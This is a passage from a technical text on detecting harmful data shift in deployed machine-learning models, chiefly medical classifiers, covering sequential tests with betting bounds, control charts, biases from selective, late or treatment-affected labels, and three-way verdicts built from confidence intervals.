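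In Santiago Víquez's *I ran 580 model-dataset experiments* (2024), a regression trained to predict each model's AUC from several drift measures did worse than assuming that AUC would stay at its value on the test set. The full account, NannyML's *We used data drift signals to estimate model performance*, describes five prediction tasks on census data from the 50 US states between 2015 and 2018, with three types of model and drift measures computed on blocks of 2,000 people. Víquez worked for NannyML, which sells software for estimating model performance, and the two methods that performed best in the comparison were NannyML's own.

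Apart from the commercial interest, the regression was fitted only on the test period, which in some cases may have supplied as few as four blocks. That is hardly enough to estimate how a dozen drift measures relate to AUC. The experiments are therefore better evidence that this relationship is difficult to learn from a short, calm period than that it doesn't exist.

### Shifts that did come with losses

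Some recent studies did find that detected drift and lost performance occurred together. Unlike the cases above, these studies measured drift from the model's own outputs, included labels in the drift signal, or involved a shift that disrupted inputs the model depended on.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicts from laboratory tests and other records whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. An MMD test on the model's outputs detected shifts between types of hospital and after one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. The detected shifts came with lower AUC, a lower area under the precision-recall curve, or both. For patients with respiratory disease, AUC fell by 0.12 after the changes in blood test ordering. It is not surprising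 that an alarm was informative, because these changes affected the model's inputs directly and the test measured their effect on its outputs.

The researchers had picked situations they thought might be harmful, though, so the study cannot show how many harmless shifts the same test would detect in an ordinary year. Subasri and colleagues also found that retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. They report that retraining after an alarm raised AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with an unchanged model. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, and the figure may be a misprint.

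Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They grouped the years once by how similar the unlabelled patient data were, and once by how well models predicting in-hospital death carried over from one year to another. Both groupings split the years at about the same point, when the hospital replaced its system of diagnosis codes. The agreement was statistically significant, with most p-values between 0.02 and 0.03. But the data covered only 12 years and one major break, and anything else that changed around the same time would have matched that break just as well. The new codes also changed how the recorded diagnoses relate to death, a concept shift that the researchers needed labels to detect.

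*TabMF* (Kamel, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest correlation. Its two methods turn each data set into a list of numbers, so that one can measure the distance between data sets. Over nine prediction tasks, the rank correlation between this distance and the average drop in accuracy was 0.93 for one method and 0.92 for the other. The lists describe the labels as well as the inputs, so they can reflect a change in the relation between the two. However, computing the distance requires labels from the target distribution, and a team that had those labels could measure the drop in accuracy directly.

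Distance can also help predict errors on single cases when the features come from a network trained for the task. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) used the features of a model trained to find security flaws to sort pieces of code by their distance from the training data. The model classified 83 percent of the nearest tenth correctly, but only 48 percent of the farthest tenth. The pattern was weaker for whole groups of code. Code from a different period was the farthest from the training data, yet the model classified 57 percent of it correctly, compared with 52 percent of the code from unfamiliar projects.

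## Testing labelled outcomes for a drop in performance

A team that has correct labels can measure the error rate directly. But only 9 percent of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes testing for lost performance separately from testing for a shift, with the null hypothesis that performance has dropped by no more than a tolerance. That tolerance is the boundary between benign and malignant shifts. An ordinary test is difficult to use here because it is designed for a single look at the data, and monitoring continues for months or years.

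### Why an accuracy curve misleads

Suppose experts grade 200 random images from the retinal clinic every week, and the model's true error rate stays at 13 percent. The measured error rate will still vary by chance, usually between about 8 and 18 percent. With a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is 18 percent, and the chance of exceeding it in any given week is a little under 2 percent. Over a year, the measured rate is more likely than not to exceed the limit at least once.

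Pooling all the labels since launch reduces the noise, but testing the pooled data after every batch creates a different problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated it with streams of random numbers that equal 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. From the first t numbers they computed the usual lower bound on the mean,

$$\bar Z_t-z_\delta\,\frac{\hat\sigma_t}{\sqrt t},$$

where $\bar Z_t$ is the average, $\hat\sigma_t$ the standard deviation, and $z_\delta$ a constant chosen so that the bound wrongly exceeds the true mean in about 10 percent of samples. The bound kept to this rate when they drew a sample of a given size and looked at it once. They then followed 1,000 streams from 20 to 1,000 numbers and looked repeatedly along the way. The share of streams in which the bound had exceeded 0.6 at least once quickly passed 10 percent.

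Each repeat of the test on the growing pool of cases adds another chance of a false alarm, as did each of the five separate tests on the retinal grades. The repeated tests share cases, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises more slowly than with independent tests, but it keeps rising. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an average of independent cases eventually differs from its true mean by more than any fixed number of standard errors. If a model's error rate is exactly at the limit, repeated testing will therefore eventually raise a false alarm.

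A team can divide the permitted false-alarm rate δ among the looks, as in the Bonferroni correction. Halving the share each time (δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on) keeps the total at δ. But with a look after every 25 numbers, the bound in this example stays roughly 0.11 below the true mean however long the stream runs, because the evidence required grows as fast as the evidence collected. Shares proportional to 1/i² for the i-th look let the bound approach the mean, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found this bound looser at every sample size than one designed for continuous checking.

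### A test that allows constant checking

Their test for a malignant shift has five steps:

1. Choose a loss with a known maximum, such as the 0-or-1 loss. Without a maximum, a few enormous losses too rare to appear in the sample could dominate the risk.
2. State the null hypothesis that the shift is benign, $R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+\varepsilon$, where ε is the tolerance.
3. From labelled source cases, compute an upper bound $U$ on the source risk. The probability that the source risk exceeds it may be at most $\delta_P$.
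4. After each labelled target case or batch, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the target risk. The probability that this bound is too high at any time, however long monitoring lasts, may be at most $\delta_Q$.
5. Raise an alarm as soon as $L_t>U+\varepsilon$.

The guarantee has a short proof. If the null hypothesis is true and both bounds are correct, then at every time t

$$L_t\le R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+\varepsilon\le U+\varepsilon,$$

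so there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the bounds to fail. The probability of that is at most $\delta_P+\delta_Q$, which the team sets equal to δ, usually by giving half to each. With δ = 0.05, the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent, whether the team checks once or a million times.

The proof holds for any kind of shift, including covariate shift and label shift, provided the labelled cases are independent and represent the distribution in question. For a fixed requirement, such as an error rate of at most 0.20, the team compares $L_t$ directly with 0.20 and needs no source sample.

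### Three ways to bound an error rate

How soon the alarm comes depends on how tight the bounds are. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest one for n source cases:

$$U=\hat R_P+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta_P)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat R_P$ is the error rate in the sample. With 1,000 cases and $\delta_P$ = 0.025, the margin is 0.043. The margin is the same whether the model is wrong half the time or almost never, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable losses possible.

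Empirical-Bernstein bounds use the estimated variance of the losses. At an error rate of 13 percent, the variance is 0.113, less than half the maximum of 0.25, so a smaller margin is enough.

Betting bounds imagine a gambler who tries to refute a candidate value m for the true risk. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that losses will be higher than m. After a case with loss $Z_i$, the wealth is multiplied by

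$$1+\lambda_i(Z_i-m),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the loss is known. If the true risk is m, the game is fair. Ville's inequality, a standard result about such games, then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ to δ. The lower bound on the risk is the smallest m that the gambler has not yet refuted by reaching 1/δ.

With m = 0.18 and a constant bet of 1, each wrong prediction multiplies the wealth by 1.82 and each right one by 0.82. If the model is wrong 30 percent of the time, the wealth grows by about 4 percent per case and reaches 40, the threshold for δ = 0.025, after about 90 cases. If the model is wrong 18 percent of the time, the wealth usually shrinks.

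The betting bound assumes that every case has the same expected loss, which is false when the risk drifts. In that case, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a type of empirical-Bernstein bound that Howard and colleagues developed in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018). It bounds the running risk, which is the average expected loss of all cases so far. In a simulation with constant risk, the betting bound was generally tighter only for small numbers of cases, so allowing for drift loosens the bound only a little. A team can keep the highest lower bound it has obtained so far only if the risk is constant, because a bound on an earlier running risk may not hold for the current one.

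### What the test detected

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tried the test on the overlapping classes whose error rates were calculated in an earlier section. They used 1,000 source cases, a tolerance of 0.05 and up to 2,000 target cases in batches of 50. They repeated the simulation 250 times for each of 20 different proportions of class 1. Betting bounds detected malignant shifts most often, and the test needed fewer cases to detect worse shifts.

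However, the test still misses some malignant shifts. The margin on the source risk was about 0.025, so the lower bound had to exceed roughly 0.127 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.202. The shift becomes malignant at an error rate of 0.177, when class 1 makes up 44 percent of cases. When that share is between 44 and about 53 percent, the test will usually not raise an alarm, no matter how many target cases it receives. Only more source cases can narrow this range.

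For comparison, they ran conformal test martingales, which also use labels and allow constant checking but test whether the cases still look like draws from a single distribution. When class 1 had a share of 0.75 from the first case, the error rate was double the source rate, but this method could not detect the problem because all the cases came from the same distribution. The method also reacted similarly to a slow benign drift (from a share of 0.10 to 0.45) and a slow harmful one (from 0.50 to 0.85).

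The next experiment used MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with artificial corruptions. A small network trained on clean digits was tested on corruptions including blur, a zigzag line across the digit, and translation, which moves the digit within the frame. A corruption counted as harmful if it raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. Over 50 runs, only translation was consistently harmful, though to a person it is arguably the mildest of these changes. Five newly trained networks gave the same result, which fits earlier findings that such networks often fail on moved digits unless their training included some.

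For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the model gave each image a set of candidate labels, and the loss was 1 if the set omitted the correct label. The researchers had tuned the sets to miss at most 10 percent of correct labels on clean images, and tolerated a rise of 5 points. Only the heaviest of three fog levels consistently raised the miss rate by more than that. When they tuned the sets to miss at most 5 percent, the sets grew larger and the fog had less effect, but the heaviest level still consistently triggered the alarm.

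### How a long good record delays the alarm

The test for the running risk consistently detected the harm in the earlier simulation in which the share of class 1 rises step by step. But that simulation started with only 200 cases at the original error rate, and harm is harder to detect when a model has worked well for years.

Suppose a model has made errors on 10 percent of 10,000 cases, and its error rate then jumps to 30 percent. After n further cases the running average is

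$$\frac{1{,}000+0.3\,n}{10{,}000+n}.$$

The average reaches 15 percent when n = 500/0.15, or about 3,333. By then the model has made 1,000 errors since the jump, 667 more than at the old rate. After 100,000 good cases, the wait would be ten times as long. The test raises its alarm even later, because the lower bound lies below the average. This delay doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only false alarms.

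*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead tests the hypothesis that the expected loss stays within the limit at every moment, not just on average since launch. The test uses a gambler who bets directly against the limit, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is again at most δ.

A better hypothesis alone does not remove the delay. Their bound on the detection time grows in proportion to how late the shift comes, because evidence from the good period counts against an alarm. Under their rule for choosing bets, the gambler in the example would bet nothing while the average loss so far is below the limit. With the full history in that average and a limit of 15 percent, the gambler would not bet on the first 3,333 bad cases.

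Timans and colleagues therefore also use a sliding window, for example the last 50 cases. The guarantee still holds if the window only sets the size of the next bet, because a bet may depend on past data in any way. If the window also removes old bets from the wealth, the team is in effect constantly starting new tests, and their false alarms add up.

Two experiments tested the method, one on photographs with a growing share of images from an unfamiliar source and the other on satellite images from the five years after a classifier's training data ended. In both, the raw running average followed the true risk but raised false alarms. The betting test kept its guarantee and, on the satellite images, detected violations sooner than the other methods with a guarantee. It was still slower than the raw average because it controls false alarms.

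### Restarting the test

An older solution is to start a new test with every case and raise an alarm as soon as any test rejects. A test that starts just after the jump excludes the earlier good results, which would delay an alarm. The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if each test has level δ, the average number of cases before a false alarm, known as the average run length, is at least 1/δ.

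At the usual δ = 0.05, the guaranteed average is only 20 cases. To guarantee an average of 10,000, each test needs a level of 0.0001. Such a strict level is practical because a successful gambler's wealth grows exponentially. In the example, a gambler who bet against a limit of 15 percent and knew the new error rate of 30 percent could increase their wealth by about 7 percent per case, reaching 10,000 after about 130 cases.

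A stricter guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) obtains it by giving later tests smaller shares of δ. The n-th test receives 6δ/(π²n²), and the shares add up to δ. A test that starts at case 10,001 must then reach a wealth of about 3 billion, which takes the same gambler about 300 cases.

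| Rule | False-alarm guarantee | Cases between the jump and the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Running average passes 15% | None | 3,333 |
| Restarted tests, each at level 0.0001 | At least 10,000 cases on average before a false alarm | About 130 |
| Restarted tests with shrinking levels | At most a 5% chance of any false alarm, ever | About 300 |

Real tests have to estimate how much to bet, so they take somewhat longer than the last two rows indicate. The choice between the guarantees depends on what an alarm leads to. If an engineer only has to look at some recent cases, an occasional false alarm is acceptable and speed matters more. If the alarm takes a product out of service, the stricter guarantee may be worth the longer delay.

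The stricter guarantee makes some extra delay unavoidable. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that this delay must grow with the logarithm of the time before the shift, even for a method that knows both distributions. Their work uses unlabelled scores, such as a classifier's confidence, but the limit also holds for losses. In their experiments, an earlier betting method took about nine times as long to detect a shift after 4,000 ordinary cases. Their own method, which restarts at every case and divides the initial wealth among the starting times, was two to five times faster than earlier methods when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 cases.

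A monitor can also pool the evidence from restarted tests. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) does this for bounded losses, without assuming a particular distribution, by tracking either the largest wealth among the tests or the sum of their wealth. Both methods guarantee the average run length. According to *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), neither the maximum nor the sum automatically keeps the stricter guarantee, even if every individual test has it.

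Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, detect a change in average loss without needing the earlier average, which helps a team that has no trustworthy source sample. But such a detector responds to any change in the error rate, including an improvement or a rise from 10 to 12 percent. Like a shift test, it can therefore raise an alarm about a benign shift, so a team that wants alarms only about malignant shifts should test against a fixed limit on the error rate.

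Comparing each month only with the month before is also unsafe. Once both months come after the jump, their error rates are similar, and a detector that has kept no older evidence will miss it.

### Control charts

Hospitals and factories have long used control charts, which plot a figure over time with limits that set off an alarm. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend adapting them to medical AI. Three types are common:

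| Chart | What it plots | What it detects best |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | The latest batch's error rate | Large, isolated jumps |
| CUSUM (cumulative sum) | The accumulated excess over a reference value | Small, lasting rises |
| EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) | An average in which older batches count less and less | Small, lasting rises |

For a rising error rate, the CUSUM chart computes

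$$S_i=\max\left(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-\mu_0-k\right)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_i$ exceeds a threshold h. Here $x_i$ is the error rate in batch i, $\mu_0$ the normal error rate, and k an allowance for small deviations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation as a common choice for k and four standard deviations for h. Because the sum can't fall below zero, good months do not build up credit that a bad month has to use up first.

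With 100 labelled cases a week and a normal error rate of 10 percent, the standard deviation of the weekly error rate is 0.03, so k is 0.015 and h is 0.12. If the error rate rises to 15 percent, the sum grows by 0.035 a week on average and passes the threshold in about four weeks. A rise to 12 percent also sets off an alarm eventually, after about 24 weeks if the sum grows at its average rate. If users accept error rates up to 15 percent, the shift behind that alarm is benign. Replacing $\mu_0+k$ with 0.15 makes the sum tend to grow only when the error rate is above the accepted limit.

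Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used a CUSUM chart to monitor differences in error rates between groups of simulated patients. At the reference threshold, the chart raised 27 false alarms and missed 8 shifts. Both kinds of error depended much more on the particular sample of simulated patients than on the disease. A threshold tuned on one group of patients did not carry over to another. The usual charts also assume that the normal mean and variance are known, but in a new clinic they have to be estimated.

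Charts can still help show whether a problem lasts. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied CUSUM to the sensitivity of cancer-detection models. The chart distinguished a temporary dip from a lasting fall below the acceptable range, with few false alarms and a short delay. Sensitivity dropped quickly in one of the two mammogram collections when the share of patients aged 80 or over rose even slightly, but the drops were small in the other.

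### Labels that arrive selectively or late

All these methods test the cases that have labels. If those cases are not representative, the guarantee holds for the wrong population.

Suppose the screening model from the earlier example, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, is used in a clinic where 10 percent of patients are ill, and doctors examine only the patients it flags. Per 1,000 patients, 90 of the 180 flags are correct. If the sensitivity falls to 0.6, the model misses 40 ill patients instead of 10, and the doctors find that 60 of 150 flags are correct, a drop from 50 to 40 percent. They would find almost the same if the sensitivity had stayed at 0.9 but the disease had become rarer, with about 7 percent of patients ill. Labels for the missed patients would distinguish the two cases, but the doctors never examine those patients.

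The clinic can remove the bias by also examining some unflagged patients, chosen at random with a known probability. If it examines one in ten, each of those patients counts ten times in the estimated error rate. This makes the estimate noisier, because a single miss among them contributes a loss of 10 instead of 1. The bounds are therefore wider, and it takes more cases to raise an alarm.

A model can also influence where labels come from. Feng and colleagues cite work on predictive policing, in which an algorithm trained on recorded crimes directs police patrols. Officers record more crime where they patrol, so retraining can send them back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

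Labels may even depend on the model's answer. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* describes control charts for software that outlines organs before radiotherapy, with clinicians' corrections as the measure of error. Clinicians corrected the outlines slightly less in routine use than during the initial evaluation, although the difference was not statistically significant. They might have come to trust the software too much, but according to the study, it is more likely that they had taken extra care during the evaluation. Fewer corrections therefore do not necessarily mean better outlines. Having a second expert draw some outlines without seeing the software's version would help to show whether the outlines had improved.

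Late labels cause less trouble for the sequential test, which can process them in batches whenever they arrive, but the alarm is late by at least the same delay. Late labels can also cause bias if the delay depends on the outcome. For example, if a model predicts readmission within 30 days, a readmission on day 3 provides a label on day 3, but nobody can record "not readmitted" until day 30. A team that scores labels as they arrive will therefore see mostly readmissions among its recent patients. It should wait until the 30 days are over for everyone discharged in a given week before scoring that week.

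Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome in the meantime, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This gives an earlier warning, but the model may predict one outcome better than the other. Zhang and colleagues use predictions in place of missing labels, which a later section covers.

### When acting on a prediction changes its label

Some labels are misleading for judging a model because people acted on its predictions and changed the outcome. Feng and colleagues give the example of a system that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Staff respond to the warning with fluids or drugs, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal. The record then shows a warning but no low blood pressure, and nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or the treatment worked.

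Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would have the event if nobody intervened. The model flags 80 of them and 120 others. Treatment then prevents half of the events among flagged patients:

| | Without treatment | As recorded after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Events among flagged patients | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Events among unflagged patients | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.67 |
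| Positive predictive value | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Error rate | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model is just as good as before, but with a tolerance of 0.03, a sequential test on enough recorded outcomes would raise an alarm. A better treatment would make the model look even worse. Replacing the model because of the alarm could harm patients.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this bias in simulations in which the model never changed. When treatment became 16 percentage points more likely, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40 percent of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65 percent. Their correction uses the model's causal effect on events, written CE, which is the event rate with the model in use minus the rate there would have been without it. If A is the event that the model flags a patient and D the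 recorded outcome, then

$$\text{corrected positive predictive value}=P(D\mid A)-\frac{\mathrm{CE}}{P(A)}.$$

In the example, CE is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04 and P(A) is 0.2, so the formula gives 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, the true value. A similar formula recovers the sensitivity of 0.80.

In practice, nobody observes what the event rate would have been without the model, so Ansari and colleagues estimate CE from the effect of the treatment and from how many patients received it before and after deployment. This requires data on everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that the data include all of it. Their method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, a single prediction per patient, and models that affect care only through their alerts.

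Feng and colleagues consider it statistically best to withhold the model's predictions for randomly selected patients, so that the model cannot affect their outcomes. This becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the model, because these patients may miss a treatment that would have helped them.

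## Reaching a verdict from a shift test and labelled outcomes

A team that tests its unlabelled images for a shift and also scores a sample of labelled ones gets two results, which can combine in four ways:

| Shift test | Labelled cases | Likely reading | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Show a loss beyond the limit | Malignant shift | Restrict the model's use, find the cause, repair the model and validate it again |
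| Rejects | Show no such loss | Benign shift, or too few labels to reveal the loss | Keep labelling until the upper bound on the risk is below the limit, and record what changed |
| Does not reject | Show a loss beyond the limit | Changed relation between inputs and labels, weak shift test, or faulty reference | Restrict the model's use, check the labels, and run a stronger shift test |
| Does not reject | Show no such loss | No sign of trouble, though both tests may be weak | Continue, and report how large a loss the labels could have revealed |

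Only the labelled cases can show whether a shift is malignant. The shift test helps to explain a drop in performance or serves as an early warning of a possible drop.

### A loss without a detected shift

Performance can drop without a detected shift because a test on unlabelled images covers only part of what can change. In the earlier example of a stricter grading scale, the error rate rose from 13 to 23 percent while the photographs stayed the same. To look for such a change, the clinic's experts can regrade a few hundred of the original validation images without seeing the old grades. If the new grades differ systematically from the old ones, the meaning of the labels has changed.

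Dolin and colleagues also propose comparing source and target images separately for each label. After the change of scale, experts label some images grade 2 that they would previously have labelled grade 1. The grade 2 images in the two samples therefore look different, even though the complete samples do not. This check needs enough labelled images of every grade. Only about 2 percent of the retinal images were grade 3 or 4, so 1,000 labelled images would include about 20 of them.

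If the grades still mean the same, the shift test may have been too weak to detect a shift, as most of the tests in the retinal study were when the patients' sex changed. The original error rate may also have been too low. Developers who try many versions of a model and report the best score on the validation images will overstate how good it is. The error rate will then be higher in use even if the data haven't shifted.

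The clinic should not wait for an explanation before it protects patients, since wrong grades do the same harm whatever their cause.

### Why finding no drop is not enough

The opposite mistake is to call a shift benign because a test on labelled cases found no significant drop. Suppose the clinic accepts an error rate of at most 15 percent, the true rate has risen to 20 percent, and experts have graded 100 random images. With a 95 percent Hoeffding interval, the lower bound exceeds 15 percent only if the model gets at least 29 of the 100 images wrong. This has about a 2 percent chance of happening, so the test would fail to detect the violation about 98 percent of the time.

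The proposal by Dolin and colleagues encourages this mistake because its decision rule accepts the null hypothesis, that any drop is within the tolerance, whenever the test does not reject it. They also recommend the test for showing that performance has held up. But rejecting this null hypothesis can only show a drop larger than the tolerance. To show that performance has held up, a team has to start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the drop exceeds the tolerance, and reject it. Medical researchers do the same in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin.

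Who has the burden of proof depends on the null hypothesis. A team that labels almost nothing will almost never have to act if the null hypothesis is that the shift is benign, but it can never clear its model if the null hypothesis is that the shift is malignant.

### Three possible verdicts

A confidence interval for the risk tests both null hypotheses at once. Let c be the highest risk that the requirement allows, and let L and U be the lower and upper ends of a 95 percent interval for $R_Q(f)$. The verdict is

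- malignant if $L>c$,
- benign if $U<c$,
- undetermined otherwise.

If the interval contains the true risk, then $L\le R_Q(f)\le U$, so the risk is above $c$ when $L>c$ and below $c$ when $U<c$. A verdict can therefore be wrong only if the interval misses the true risk, which happens in at most 5 percent of samples.

For the error rate on n random labelled cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

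$$\hat R_Q\pm\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With a limit of 15 percent, the verdicts look like this:

| Labelled cases | Observed error rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0% to 23.6% | Undetermined |
| 400 | 10% | 3.2% to 16.8% | Undetermined |
| 1,600 | 10% | 6.6% to 13.4% | Benign |
| 1,600 | 14% | 10.6% to 17.4% | Undetermined |
| 400 | 25% | 18.2% to 31.8% | Malignant |

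Quadrupling the number of labels halves the width of the interval. If $d$ is the distance between the observed error rate and the limit, a verdict takes more than $\log(40)/(2d^2)$ labels. With a limit of 15 percent, that is about 740 labels for an observed rate of 10 percent and about 18,400 for 14 percent, so a model that only just meets its requirement takes many labels to clear.

Hoeffding's inequality is simple, but it gives a wider interval than necessary here. When answers are scored as right or wrong and the results are checked only once, an exact binomial interval is narrower. With 40 errors in 400 cases, it runs from about 7 to 13 percent, so the same 400 labels would support a benign verdict. The team has to choose the method before it sees the results, because picking whichever interval gives the preferred verdict raises the chance of a wrong verdict.

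If the standard is a tolerance ε above the source risk, the verdict must also account for uncertainty about the source risk, whose interval runs from $L_P$ to $U_P$. The shift is malignant if $L>U_P+\varepsilon$ and benign if $U<L_P+\varepsilon$. For example, a source error rate of 13 percent on 1,000 validation cases gives an interval from 8.7 to 17.3 percent. With a tolerance of 5 points, a malignant verdict requires a lower bound above 22.3 percent, and a benign verdict requires an upper bound below 13.7 percent. If the true error rate in use lies between these figures, new labels from the clinic probably won't produce a verdict, however many the team collects. The team would need more source labels or a fixed requirement.

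These intervals hold for a single look at the data, with a sample size fixed in advance. A team that plans five looks can use a 99 percent interval at each. With 1,600 labels and 10 percent errors, this interval runs from about 6 to 14 percent, so the verdict is still benign. A team that wants to check after every batch, with no fixed end, needs the time-uniform bounds of the previous section. A benign verdict applies only to the patients and period from which the labelled cases came, so the team needs new labels when it next detects a shift.

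The clinic should decide beforehand what to do while the verdict is undetermined. One option is to have a doctor grade every image during that time, which protects patients and produces the missing labels quickly.

### Labelling the most unusual cases

Labelling is expensive, so a team may choose to label the examples where trouble seems most likely. The malignancy check that Rabanser and colleagues proposed does this. Once the domain classifier has detected a shift, it ranks the held-out target images by how confidently it marks them as new. The team then labels the top-ranked images and compares the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on source data.

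The check gave plausible verdicts in their experiments. One used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. The source data contained views from 0 to 175 degrees, and the target data contained views from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected the shift easily, but the classifier was as accurate as before, so the verdict was benign. The original division of MNIST, with its slightly different sixes, also came out as benign. When the researchers rotated, moved and zoomed digits by a medium amount (up to 40 degrees and 20 percent), accuracy on the most unusual digits was far below the source accuracy, so the verdict was malignant. The researchers had labels for all the digits and used them to confirm that true accuracy fell further as more digits were altered.

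Rabanser and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that someone can supply correct labels. But they report that they could approximate the target accuracy well with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than images. For 10,000 images, that would mean 10 to 100 labels.

The approximation fails when the unusual images do not represent the rest. Suppose the shift has altered 10 percent of the target cases. The model's accuracy is 0.40 on these and 0.95 on the others, so its true accuracy is

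$$0.10\times 0.40+0.90\times 0.95=0.895.$$

If the domain classifier ranks the altered cases first, the check gives an accuracy of 0.40. A clinic that requires 0.85 would then call the shift malignant, even though the model meets the requirement. The 0.40 is still worth knowing, particularly if the altered cases come from one group of patients, but the requirement refers to a different accuracy.

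The check can also miss a malignant shift. Suppose a clinic photographs a tenth of its patients with a new camera, while its old camera slowly goes out of focus. The domain classifier easily picks out the new camera's images. The model's accuracy is 0.97 on those images but has dropped to 0.80 on the blurred ones. Overall accuracy is 0.817, which is below the requirement, but the check gives 0.97 because it reflects only the new camera's images.

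The check worked on COIL-100 probably because every target image showed an object from a new angle, so the top-ranked images resembled the others. The saving in labels does not depend on the ranking either, because the precision of a random sample depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on how many images the clinic has. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random sample of 100 gives the overall error rate to within about 14 percentage points, whether it comes from 10,000 images or ten million.

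### Sampling without bias

The simplest remedy is to label a random sample of all target cases. A team that wants to learn more about the unusual ones can instead give them a higher chance of selection and correct for this afterwards. Let N be the number of target cases, S the set that the team labels, and $\pi_i$ the probability with which it selects case i. The estimate of the risk is

$$\hat R_Q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\ell(f(x_i),y_i)}{\pi_i}.$$

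Case i is selected with probability $\pi_i$ and, if selected, adds its loss divided by $\pi_i$. On average it adds exactly its loss, so the estimate is right on average. This works only if every case has some chance of selection. In the malignancy check, cases below the top of the ranking are never selected, so no weighting can account for them.

In the example with 10 percent altered cases, suppose the team can label 400 cases and the domain classifier separates the altered cases perfectly. The team labels a fixed number from each group, then estimates overall accuracy by weighting the accuracy on altered cases by 0.1 and the accuracy on the rest by 0.9. The standard error of this estimate is the typical size of its chance error.

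| Labels on altered cases | Labels on other cases | Standard error, overall accuracy | Standard error, altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 (random sample) | About 360 | 1.5 points | 7.7 points |
| 80 | 320 | 1.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 200 | 200 | 1.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 0 | No estimate | 2.4 points |

With 80 labels on altered cases, the overall estimate is as precise as one from about 625 random labels. Splitting the labels evenly makes the overall estimate slightly less precise but cuts the standard error for the altered cases from 5.5 to 3.5 points. A real domain classifier separates the groups imperfectly, which reduces these gains but does not bias the estimate, because the weights depend only on the selection probabilities.

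Dolin and colleagues suggest borrowing from active learning, a family of methods for choosing which cases to label. A team could, for example, train several models and label the cases on which they disagree. This is a good way to find failures, but the error rate among such cases is usually higher than the overall rate, so a verdict based on them needs the same correction. To estimate how common a disease has become, Dolin and colleagues instead recommend spreading the labels across patient groups.

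### What a shift test adds to labelled cases

Labelled cases decide the verdict, so a team with plenty of representative labels that arrive quickly could do without a shift test. For example, an online shop that learns within minutes whether a customer clicked on a recommendation can simply monitor the click rate. In medicine, labels are usually late or expensive, so a shift test helps in several ways.

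A shift test can raise an alarm earlier than labelled performance monitoring. If a model predicts readmission within 30 days, its labels are incomplete until a month after discharge, but a shift test on the patients' records can reject within days. The clinic can have doctors review the predictions while it waits for the labels.

The shift test also helps a team decide when to label more images. Suppose a clinic normally grades 20 random images a week. At that pace, collecting the 740 labels in the earlier example takes 37 weeks. If a shift alarm prompts the clinic to grade 400 a week, it takes less than two weeks.

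The images at the top of the domain classifier's ranking often suggest why the error rate rose, which can't be determined from the error rate alone. For example, they may all have the dark rim of a new camera. Rabanser and colleagues found the most and least unusual images useful for describing the shift in all their experiments. The ranking is less useful for estimating accuracy.

### Identifying the kind of shift

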